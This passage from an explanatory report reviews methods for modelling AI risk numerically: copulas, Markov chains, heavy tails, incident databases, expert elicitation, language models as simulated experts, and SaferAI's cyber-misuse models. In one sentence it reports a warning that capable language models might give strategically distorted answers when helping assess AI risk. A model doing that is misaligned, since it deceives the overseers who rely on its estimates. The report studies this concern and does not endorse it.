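Sometimes two quantities rise and fall together but the analyst cannot say why. A copula can represent this pattern without a cause. It rests on Sklar's theorem, which Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies to business processes that use AI at one or more stages. For two variables, the theorem states that any joint distribution *F* can be written as

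F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

Here F₁ and F₂ describe each variable on its own, and the copula *C* describes only the dependence between them. The analyst can therefore estimate the number of fraudulent claims and the average loss per fraud separately, then model how they are related. To simulate a Gaussian copula, the most familiar kind, the program draws two normally distributed numbers with a chosen correlation, converts each into a percentile, and looks up the number of claims and the loss at those percentiles.

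The choice of copula matters most for extreme events. Suppose two AI services each have a 1% chance of a disastrous year. Their disasters will fall in the same year once every 10,000 years on average if they are independent, and once every 100 if they always coincide. Under a Gaussian copula, events become closer to independent as they become more extreme, unless they are perfectly correlated. A t-copula allows extreme events to keep coinciding. Only data on joint disasters could show which copula is right, and hardly any exist for AI.

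A copula also doesn't help an analyst predict the effects of a change. If the retailer bought a separate receipt reader for the second check, the analyst would have to guess the new correlation, whereas a Bayesian network would show which arrow to remove.

Markov chains represent dependence over time. The system is always in one of a few states, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. Perrier suggests states such as normal operation, partial failure, major failure and repair. Replacing a person with an AI system may make partial failures rarer but a direct jump from normal operation to major failure more likely.

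Suppose the refund agent can be normal or faulty, and on faulty days it pays out the full $50,000 that the cap allows. In one version, it has a 1% chance of becoming faulty each day, and staff have a 50% chance of fixing a fault each day. In another version, faults are five times rarer (0.2% a day), but staff are five times less likely to notice and fix one on a given day (10%). In both versions, the agent is faulty on about 2% of days over the long run, or about seven days a year, so the expected loss is the same. But the average fault lasts two days and costs $100,000 in the first version, and lasts ten days and costs $500,000 in the second. An analyst who treated every day as independent would miss this difference, which could determine whether the retailer survives.

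The assumption that only the current state matters is often wrong for attackers. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where an attacker learns from the first 100 failures before making the 101st attempt. Treating the attempts as independent and identical would understate the chance that one eventually succeeds. An analyst can add states for what the attacker has learned, but the number of states soon becomes unmanageable, and few of the probabilities of moving between them can be observed.

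### Conditioning only on the previous step

SaferAI takes a shortcut with attacks that have many steps. For steps s₁ to sₙ, the exact rule is

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × P(s₃ given s₁ and s₂) × …

To estimate each step's probability given all the earlier steps, experts would have to keep a growing list of conditions in mind. SaferAI instead asks them to assume only that the previous step succeeded, so the third factor becomes P(s₃ given s₂) rather than P(s₃ given s₁ and s₂). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argues that the two are equivalent because an attack that fails at any step fails as a whole.

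That reason is not enough on its own. Suppose half of all attackers are experts, who always succeed at steps 1 and 3, and half are novices, who always fail at both. Everyone has a 50% chance of succeeding at step 2. Only experts can complete the attack, and half of them do, so the true probability is 25%. If novices can attempt step 2 without having completed step 1, half of the people who succeed at step 2 are novices. P(s₃ given s₂) is then 50%, and the shortcut gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% instead of 25%.

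The shortcut is exact if success at a step implies success at all the earlier ones. If nobody can reach step 2 without completing step 1, everyone who succeeds at step 2 is an expert, P(s₃ given s₂) is 100%, and the answer is 25% again. Many attacks work like this, since an attacker cannot move around inside a network before getting into it. (The shortcut is also exact if the earlier steps give no further information about the next one, but attackers' differing skill makes this unlikely.)

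SaferAI's steps do not always meet the condition. They are categories of action from MITRE ATT&CK, and attackers may repeat them or take them in a different order from the one in the calculation. For example, a criminal can buy stolen passwords before getting into any network, so obtaining passwords does not imply having got in. The remedy is to add a few words to the question, so that experts estimate the chance of success among attackers who have completed *all* the earlier steps.

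Even where the shortcut is exact, it limits which probabilities the network can be used to calculate. SaferAI acknowledges that its networks give the probability that a whole attack succeeds, but not arbitrary other probabilities, such as how likely one step is to succeed given success at another.

### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. People's heights have a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. Losses from cyberattacks probably have a heavy tail, since a few incidents cost thousands of times as much as a typical one.

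Perrier proposes modelling such losses as a mixture. With probability 1 − ε the loss comes from an ordinary distribution, and with a small probability ε it comes from a heavy-tailed one:

F(x) = (1 − ε) × F_ordinary(x) + ε × F_extreme(x)

Suppose one successful fraud in 1,000 also exposes customers' records and costs the retailer $10 million. With the skilled fraudsters included, the retailer suffers 15.6 successful frauds a year, so such a leak happens about once in 64 years. It adds $156,000 to the expected yearly loss, twice as much as all the ordinary frauds together. The total is then about $234,000.

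The mean is misleading here because most years cost about $78,000 and a few cost over $10 million, so no actual year is close to the mean. It is also hard to estimate from experience. A retailer with ten years of records has an 86% chance of never having seen a leak, in which case it would estimate its expected loss at about a third of the true value.

With heavier tails, the mean depends almost entirely on an assumption about events that nobody has observed. Suppose the chance that a large loss exceeds *x* is ($1 million / x)ᵏ, for any *x* above $1 million. The average large loss is $2 million if *k* is 2 and $11 million if *k* is 1.1. If *k* is 1 or less, the average is infinite because the rare enormous losses outweigh everything else. A few dozen incidents would not be enough to distinguish a *k* of 1.1 from a *k* of 1. Perrier would let specialists choose the weight and shape of the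 tail at first and revise both as incidents accumulate.

Banks and insurers therefore report other measures alongside the mean. Value-at-risk at level α is the smallest loss that a year's actual loss will stay within with probability α:

VaR_α = the smallest x for which P(loss ≤ x) ≥ α

Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of years. For the retailer, taking all the rates as known, the two measures give very different impressions:

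| Measure | Yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Mean | $234,000 |
| Value-at-risk, 95% | $115,000 |
| Value-at-risk, 99% | over $10 million |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | about $3.2 million |

The 95% value-at-risk is lower than the mean, because a leak happens in only about 1.6% of years and so lies beyond the 95% mark. It would be $115,000 whether a leak cost $10 million or $10 billion. Perrier mentions the criticism that value-at-risk ignores the shape of the distribution past the chosen level. Expected shortfall reflects the size of the leak, but this makes it depend on the part of the distribution that analysts know least about.

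SaferAI's models probably understate tail risks. Their experts estimate uncertainty about an average, and few people can account for very rare disasters when doing so. The PERT distribution also has a fixed maximum, so no simulation run can produce a larger value. The results can still be strongly skewed. In the human experts' estimates for ransomware against small firms, the mean total risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling tail risks separately.

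### Orders of magnitude instead of numbers

All these methods need numbers that, for many AI risks, nobody can estimate with confidence. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors only to place each scenario in broad bands of likelihood and severity. The nine likelihood bands run from LL-8 (odds between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10) down to LL-0 (less likely than 1 in 10¹²). The seven bands in between cover eleven factors of ten, so some span more than one. The six severity bands run from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. A fixed table converts each of the 54 combinations into a risk level from 0 to 9.

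Assessors break a scenario into conditional steps. In a simple case, the likelihood is the chance that the capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. Assessors record their evidence and assumptions for each scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that bands discourage false precision and spare assessors the work of putting an uncertainty range on every number.

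Grouping risks into bands is reasonable when estimates differ by a factor of ten anyway, but it discards considerable information. On a scale with one band for each factor of ten, the retailer's joint failure rate would fall in the same band (between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100) whether it was 0.002 or 0.0065, so the assessor would not see the dependence that tripled the expected loss. A safeguard that cut a risk by four fifths might also leave its band unchanged, while a trivial improvement near a boundary could change it.

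The imprecision also grows with each step. If three steps each have a likelihood between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the whole scenario has a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. Assessors can do better by estimating the steps as numbers and converting only the final result into a band.

Wisakanto and colleagues combine scenarios by taking the highest risk level, so that milder scenarios don't dilute a severe one. A system with one scenario at level 6 gets the same overall result as a system with 20, although the second is more dangerous. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the framework also keeps their highest estimate. This guards against underestimation, but a larger team will tend to report a higher risk for the same system because it is more likely to include someone with an unusually high estimate.

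## Data for each framework

Deterministic analysis and probabilistic modelling need different data. The table lists them, with examples from the refund agent.

| Framework | Data it needs | Refund agent example | Usual sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | a credible worst case | the agent approves every fraudulent claim | scenario searches, past incidents |
| Deterministic | evidence on how the system and its safeguards respond | the cap holds, and staff find a fault within two days | tests, drills, proofs |
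| Deterministic | a defensible limit | the retailer can afford to lose $100,000 | accounts, laws, standards |
| Probabilistic | event frequencies | 2,400 fraudulent claims a year | company records, incident data, experts |
| Probabilistic | conditional probabilities | the second check's miss rate for claims that fooled the agent | tests, experts |
| Probabilistic | loss distributions | $5,000 for most frauds, $10 million for a rare leak | accounts, insurance claims, experts |
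| Probabilistic | evidence on dependence | skilled fraudsters get past both safeguards more often | joint tests, records of joint failures |

A deterministic analysis can work with little data. The retailer needed only the cap and the delay to calculate its $100,000 bound. But if the analyst forgets that the agent can also issue store credit, the system still passes, and the result doesn't show the omission. In a probabilistic model, missing data more often lead to a wrong number. If the retailer receives 4,800 fraudulent claims a year instead of 2,400, its expected loss is twice the estimate. An analyst who doubts a number can give it a wider distribution, but not to a case that nobody has thought of.

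Probabilistic models, like deterministic ones, can omit scenarios, and Jackson and colleagues warn that many current probabilistic models may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can be enough to compare two safeguards, but not to show that a system's risk is below a limit. Deterministic analyses also use some numbers, and an error in one of them reverses the result only if it exceeds the safety margin.

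Evidence on dependence is the hardest to collect, because a model with *n* inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, or 45 pairs for ten inputs. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, an assumption they consider rarely justified. A deterministic analyst can avoid the problem by assuming that the safeguards fail together.

The limit is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, so no dataset can supply a defensible one. Analysts can borrow a limit from another industry, such as aviation's one in a billion flight hours, or from the law. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced AI models, describes catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An analyst could adopt those figures as a limit, although the law uses them to define which risks developers must assess, not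 how much harm developers may cause.

### Base rates and incident records

A base rate is the share of past occasions on which an event happened. The retailer can calculate one from its accounts, which show the frauds it discovered and all the refunds it paid. The nearest equivalents for AI in general are public databases of incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes two of the best known. The AI Incident Database relies on contributors to submit any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news articles. If articles about one event appear more than four days apart, the monitor may count it twice.

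The number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share reported

Usually only the number of recorded incidents is known. If a database records 40 incidents one year and 60 the next, the systems may have become 50% more dangerous, people may have used them three times as much while each use became half as dangerous, or use and danger may have stayed the same while the share of incidents reported rose from 4% to 6%.

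Self-driving cars are one of the few AI systems for which incident databases can be checked against mandatory reports. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database gained at most four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123. The researchers also used each source separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

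The comparison is slightly unfair as a test of the database, since journalists rarely cover minor crashes and serious ones may follow a different pattern. Still, an estimate of how often self-driving cars collide would be badly wrong if it relied on the database, and most other AI systems have no mandatory record that would reveal such an error.

The mileage figures also affect the trend. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the difference to the growing number of miles driven, although the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.274). They had no equivalent of mileage for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, so they used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This indicates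 interest in the tools, but the number of deepfakes could grow much faster or slower.

The share of incidents that reach a database also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI brings in more reports, but incidents with familiar systems stop being news. The researchers suspect that under-reporting is the much larger problem. Coverage also varies by company and type of harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on news coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that sudden, alarming events are more likely to be recorded than slow harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

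Incident records are even less informative about the other inputs to a probabilistic model. *Whose Risks Count?* has no figures for what the incidents cost, so an analyst cannot derive a loss distribution from it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* lists only one main failure for each incident, which hides how often one failure led to another. These gaps matter less for a deterministic analysis, because one well-documented incident is enough to show that a severe case is credible, however many similar incidents went unreported.

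Even a complete record goes out of date when the system changes. If the retailer switches to a new AI model every four months, each version handles only about 800 fraudulent claims. Even if a version made no mistakes on those claims, its failure rate could still be nearly 0.4% by the 3/n rule. The retailer could pool the records of several versions only if it had reason to think they fail equally often.

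To estimate uplift, an analyst also needs a base rate for a world without AI assistance. SaferAI took its baselines for cyberattacks from news coverage, government agencies, police forces and security companies. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, most of these data come from before attackers widely used AI. Such data will become harder to find. Jackson and colleagues expect criminals to build AI into their operations in ways that outsiders cannot see, and they note that public lists of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped. Analysts will increasingly have to choose between old data that are outdated in other ways and recent data that already include some of the uplift.

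Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on their frequency. The bound is loose, because by the 3/n rule, twenty years without an attack would still be compatible with a 15% chance of one each year. It also applies to the future only if AI has not changed the odds.

### Reporting duties and near misses

Laws are beginning to require better records. SB 53 has required incident reports within 15 days since January 2026, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027. These duties should reduce under-reporting of the worst incidents. To calculate a rate from the reports, analysts will still need a measure of use, such as the hours agents spend working, comparable to mileage for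 cars. Critical incidents should also be rare, so collecting enough of them to estimate a frequency may take years.

Near misses (failures caught before they cause harm) are more common. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting near-miss logs and audit data directly from the organisations that use AI. Aviation has a mature system for confidential near-miss reports, while AI in healthcare and content moderation has nothing as standardised. At the original error rates, the retailer's agent would wrongly approve 48 fraudulent claims a year, and the second check would catch about 43 of them. A log of those catches would give the retailer about nine times as many events to learn from as the five successful frauds. It would also help measure the joint failure rate if the retailer eventually discovers the frauds that got through.

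### Probabilities from news reports

Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026), in *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, tried to build probabilistic models directly from news reports of incidents. Their method has three main steps:

1. Collect reports from the OECD's archive and remove duplicates.
2. Have a language model extract the AI system, its purpose, the people at risk, the hazard and the hazard's causes from each report, using a fixed list of terms.
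3. Count how often these terms occur together and convert the counts into probabilities.

The language model was chosen by comparing three small candidates on 100 hand-annotated reports. The finished model can be queried to find, for example, which hazards appear with a given type of AI system. It also assigns probabilities to the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act. For facial recognition, the example output gives 33.3% for "unacceptable" risk, 16.7% for "high", 16.7% for "limited" and 33.3% for "minimal".

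These probabilities are shares of news reports, not rates of harm. They would stay the same if every kind of incident became ten times as common, and they don't show how many people facial recognition has harmed. The four values are also consistent with a sample of only six reports. In the example, the model's rule is to monitor any system with at least 30% of its reports in the "unacceptable" category. If the sample was six reports, removing one of the two "unacceptable" ones would lower the share to 20%, and the system would no longer meet the threshold for monitoring.

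Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that sparse or biased news coverage would distort the results, and they propose using more sources. More reports would make the shares more stable, but the news would still not show how often people used facial recognition without incident. The extracted chains of causes may be more useful for building scenarios than for estimating how likely they are.

### Asking experts

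When records are missing, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates from specialists. Experts can help a deterministic analyst decide whether a worst case is credible, but probabilistic models depend on them much more. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. SaferAI uses a variant called the IDEA protocol, which has four steps:

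1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question alone and gives a best guess, a range and a level of confidence in that range.
2. **Discuss.** The experts compare their answers and reasons with the help of a facilitator.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second set of answers in private.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second set.

The discussion can expose misunderstandings, such as two experts disagreeing only because they read the question differently. Private second answers make it easier for experts to keep an unpopular view. Experts also choose their own confidence level, because they tend to misjudge how wide a range must be to contain the truth, say, 90% of the time.

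The method of combining experts' answers can affect the result more than their discussion does. Suppose eight of nine experts expect AI to create 100 new attackers and one expects 10,000. The median is 100, but the average is 1,200, which is not close to anyone's answer. An equally weighted average is simple and seems fair, but it can let one expert determine most of the result.

The alternative is performance weighting, which the statistician Roger Cooke developed into a standard method. The analyst adds test questions with known answers. Experts score well if their ranges are narrow and contain the true answers about as often as they should. The analyst gives more weight to experts with better scores and can give none to an expert who does badly enough. The estimate would drop to 100 if the expert who said 10,000 failed the test questions, and rise above 1,200 if that expert did best.

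Performance weighting works only if the test questions resemble the real ones. A cybersecurity specialist could predict next year's benchmark scores accurately and still be unable to estimate how many people will turn to crime because of AI. The weights may also make little difference. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) revisits a 2019 study of sea-level rise in which the performance-weighted median for 2050 under strong warming was close to the equal-weighted one.

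### SaferAI's ransomware study

SaferAI applied the IDEA protocol to its model of ransomware attacks on small firms. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated ten inputs at five levels of AI capability, each defined by a benchmark task that the AI could only just manage. Each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with four numbers per estimate, for a total of 400 numbers along with written reasons. Between the rounds, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) led an online discussion.

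To reduce the work, SaferAI did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. This is sensible for one step but can hide uplift when there are several. If four steps each have an 85% chance of success, all four succeed 52% of the time. If AI made all four certain, it would nearly double the attack's chance of success, but a model that kept them at their baseline values would show no change.

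The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% while a number of attackers has no fixed limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew with the AI's capability. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five capability levels. These odd answers may have been sincere views or mistakes. SaferAI gave all nine experts equal weight, so it had no test questions that could help to distinguish the two.

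SaferAI also examined whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it calculated the rank correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert always gave wider ranges for answers further from the average. The mean correlation was 0.38. Individual results ranged from 0.8 down to 0.08, where the expert's stated certainty was almost unrelated to how far their guesses were from the average.

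This is weak evidence about the quality of the estimates. A confident dissenter may be right, and SaferAI acknowledges that the whole group could be far from the truth. The calculation also used the width of each range without adjusting for the expert's stated confidence. Two experts who both answer "10% to 30%" count as equally uncertain, even if one is 50% confident in the range and the other 90%.

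A larger panel is not necessarily more accurate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a three-round survey, conducted in late 2025, of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years was above 10% if current practices continued. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, so it would shrink with more experts even if they all made the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

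In this study, "catastrophic" outcomes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. An expert could estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe by considering only financial losses. If an analyst entered that 10% in a risk model as the chance of more than a million deaths, the result could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

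### Language models as experts

Human panels are slow and expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. A 1990 assessment of five US nuclear plants needed several hundred experts over several years. SaferAI's nine cyber models contain thousands of values, so SaferAI tried using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate them. It asked Claude to answer as five different kinds of security expert, with a separate prompt for each.

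For the ransomware model, SaferAI compared these answers with those of the human experts. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and these gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the estimates of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage per attack were all 70% lower, their product would be 2.7% of the human figure. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

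The 6% difference is weaker evidence of agreement because both the experts and the language model saw the baseline values before they answered. If the baseline for a step is 50% and the experts raise it to 60%, a program that repeated the baseline would be within 17% of their estimate. The language model's estimates also varied less than the experts' and sometimes fell when the AI's assumed capability rose, which makes no sense if a more capable AI can do everything a weaker one can.

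Unclear questions may explain some of the disagreement. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. The two models gave surprisingly low figures for the ransom. The instructions said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. In each panel of five simulated experts, four started from the product of these numbers, $165,000, although the question was about the $550,000 loss. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every capability level. The $165,000 starting point is 70% too low, the same as the largest gap in SaferAI's comparison. This may be a coincidence, since neither study traces SaferAI's gap to this question.

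Estimates of the number of attackers and attempts still differed after rewording. Claude Opus 4.1 predicted more uplift than the humans at high capability levels, whereas SaferAI's language model had tended to predict less. Multiplying all the estimates by a fixed factor therefore can't correct them.

Lorenz and Fritz also tested language models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark and asked the models to estimate it from the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark. The ranges they gave contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. Estimating a score from those of similar agents is also much easier than estimating how many criminals will adopt a new tool.

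Simulated experts' answers depend more on the underlying model than on the persona. In the first round, two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on two models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of each other's answers, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. The five experts' opinions are therefore not independent, since the model is a common source of error for the whole panel, and using several models shows the uncertainty better than adding personas. Jackson and colleagues also warn that language models could share the biases of the systems they would help assess, because they are built in the same way, and that more capable models might even give strategically distorted answers.

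### Automated risk forecasts

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, launched a public dashboard of AI-generated forecasts called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). Four leading models search the web, read sources and estimate the probability of various disasters, and AIRO publishes the median. The institute updates the forecasts weekly and describes them as a supplement to human estimates in *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Its launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives these probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population:

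| By the end of | AIRO | Human experts, similar question |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Even this fivefold range may understate the uncertainty, because two of the four models come from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and models from the same developer are likely to share some errors.

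AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected. Each language model forecasts what the top score on a general index of AI capability will be in six months, then estimates the risk if that score is at the 75th percentile of its forecast. In that case, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, or about 0.67%. The index therefore serves as a key risk indicator, although the link between the index and the risk is a language model's estimate.

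The main evidence for trusting such forecasts comes from ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting accuracy. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. Failing to find a difference does not show that none exists. The institute also cautions that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It extends them to new questions with a statistical method that becomes less reliable over time.

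Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams do better. It also argues that some AI systems may copy prediction markets. Forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the concern about copying is important for AIRO because, if an AI system does well mainly by repeating market prices, its record is weak evidence of its accuracy on catastrophes for which no informative market exists.

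ForecastBench also tests a different skill, since many of its questions concern things like share prices and have answers within weeks. Cassi's system, which combines several models in a specialised process, is not one of the four in AIRO either. The results are good evidence that AI can forecast ordinary events about as well as skilled people, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same for unprecedented events.

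If no AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, that will do little to show whether a forecast of 0.47% was better than one of 5%, because even the 5% forecast implies a 95% chance of no catastrophe. The institute can learn more from AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms, such as cyber incidents, because some of these will happen soon and often enough to check the forecasts.

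## What published models of AI risk have found

Few researchers have built a model of AI risk that produces a numerical estimate of harm. SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks, from December 2025, are the most detailed attempt. Other researchers have modelled computer worms, biological attacks and loss of human control over AI.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

SaferAI asked how much economic damage each of nine kinds of cyberattack causes in a year, and how AI changes the total. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. A language model estimated the effect of AI in all nine, and human experts did so for one, ransomware against small firms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares three situations:

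- a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI;
- attackers with the best AI of October 2025, which could complete 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software flaws;
- attackers with "saturated" AI, which can complete every task in both benchmarks.

The baseline for ransomware against small firms assumes ten gangs of about ten people, with each gang making 200 attempts a year. About 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $815,000, mostly for recovery rather than the ransom. Total losses are about $104 million a year. As a check, SaferAI calculated that the ransoms would bring in about $210,000 a year per gang member before costs, which it considered plausible. This supports the baseline but not the estimates of what AI adds.

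With the AI of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios:

| Scenario | Total risk | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing by amateurs | higher (largest rise) | many more attacks; better personalised emails |
| Data theft | higher | many more attacks, but no better chance of success |
| Break-ins by access brokers | higher | better chance of success, though another factor fell |
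| Denial of service | higher | better chance of success, though another factor fell |
| Ransomware, small firms | higher | more attackers and more successful attacks |
| Ransomware, large firms | lower | smaller ransoms |
| Sabotage, small infrastructure sites | higher | better chance of success |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure sites | higher | better chance of success, but little help with sophisticated exploits |
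| Espionage by the most capable states | lower | all four factors fell |

Saturated AI raised the totals further. SaferAI found no consistent relationship between attackers' skill and how much AI helped them, so the models do not support the common view that AI mainly helps the least skilled attackers. They also did not clearly show that AI lets ransomware gangs move on to bigger victims. For infrastructure, saturated AI drew relatively more attackers to large sites, but successful attacks grew less there than at small sites.

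The two decreases are probably not real. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but its ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. This lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 100 and a range from 20 to 1,000. By the PERT formula, its mean is 237. If the language model's estimate has the same best guess but a range from 80 to 130, the mean drops to 102. The same effect may have made the increases in the other scenarios look too small.

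### Where the increase comes from

SaferAI divides an increase in risk among the four factors by comparing logarithms. If the total risk quadruples and the number of attackers doubles, the extra attackers account for log 2 / log 4, or half, of the increase. No factor dominated across the nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The reasons the language model generated were that more attempts attract more police attention and need more infrastructure.

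The language model's most likely values for ransomware against small firms allow a rough version of this calculation. It keeps the steps that SaferAI did not ask about at their baseline values:

| Factor | Baseline | October 2025 AI | Saturated AI | Share of increase, October 2025 | Share of increase, saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 | 21% | 34% |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 215 | 250 | 8% | 13% |
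| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% | 57% | 44% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 | 13% | 9% |

SaferAI's own attribution uses means, so its shares will differ somewhat. In this version, a higher chance of success contributes most to the increase at both levels, but new gangs account for a larger share as AI improves. This shift matters to defenders because stronger passwords and backups reduce the chance of success but do little to stop people from becoming criminals.

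The human experts' answers also show which steps of an attack hold criminals back most. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's later summary of the project, measures this by each step's share of the attack's total "surprisal", where a step's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its chance of success. In an attack with two steps, one with a 50% chance and one with an 80% chance, the harder step accounts for 76% of the surprisal. Without AI, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle for ransomware gangs than moving between machines inside the network. With the AI of October 2025, the order reversed, because AI helped a lot with the first task and little with the second. A firm that set its priorities from old incident reports might therefore focus its defenses on the wrong step.

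### How uncertain the totals are

For ransomware against small firms with October 2025 AI, the language model's estimates give a most likely total of about $103 million a year, but 90% of the simulated totals lie between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a 200-fold range. With saturated AI, the most likely total is $196 million and the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. The difference between the two most likely totals is small compared with the uncertainty about either.

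These ranges also leave out the disagreement between the language model and the human experts, whose estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. SaferAI acknowledges that the results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. Questioning the human experts about one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

Another assumption shifts the estimates in the opposite direction. SaferAI kept defences fixed while attackers' AI improved, reasoning that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. This is reasonable for a small water company over one year, but less so for a large software firm that can run the same AI on its own code before releasing it. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and thinks the models are more useful for comparisons, such as which mitigations to prioritise.

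### How far AI has overtaken the benchmarks

The AI that SaferAI modeled as "current" is now badly out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that the model solved every exercise in the 35-task version of Cybench that the company uses. On that benchmark, AI reached the level SaferAI had treated as hypothetical within about six months. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded the previous Mythos model across its internal cyber tests.

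The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has also had trouble keeping its estimates current. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. At one doubling every 4.7 months, capabilities would have grown about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026.

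An analyst who wants a present-day figure from SaferAI's models should set the Cybench score to its maximum. The BountyBench score matters more because the human experts' risk estimates depended much more strongly on it, and a perfect score on Cybench does not imply a perfect score on BountyBench.

### Counting the attacker's costs

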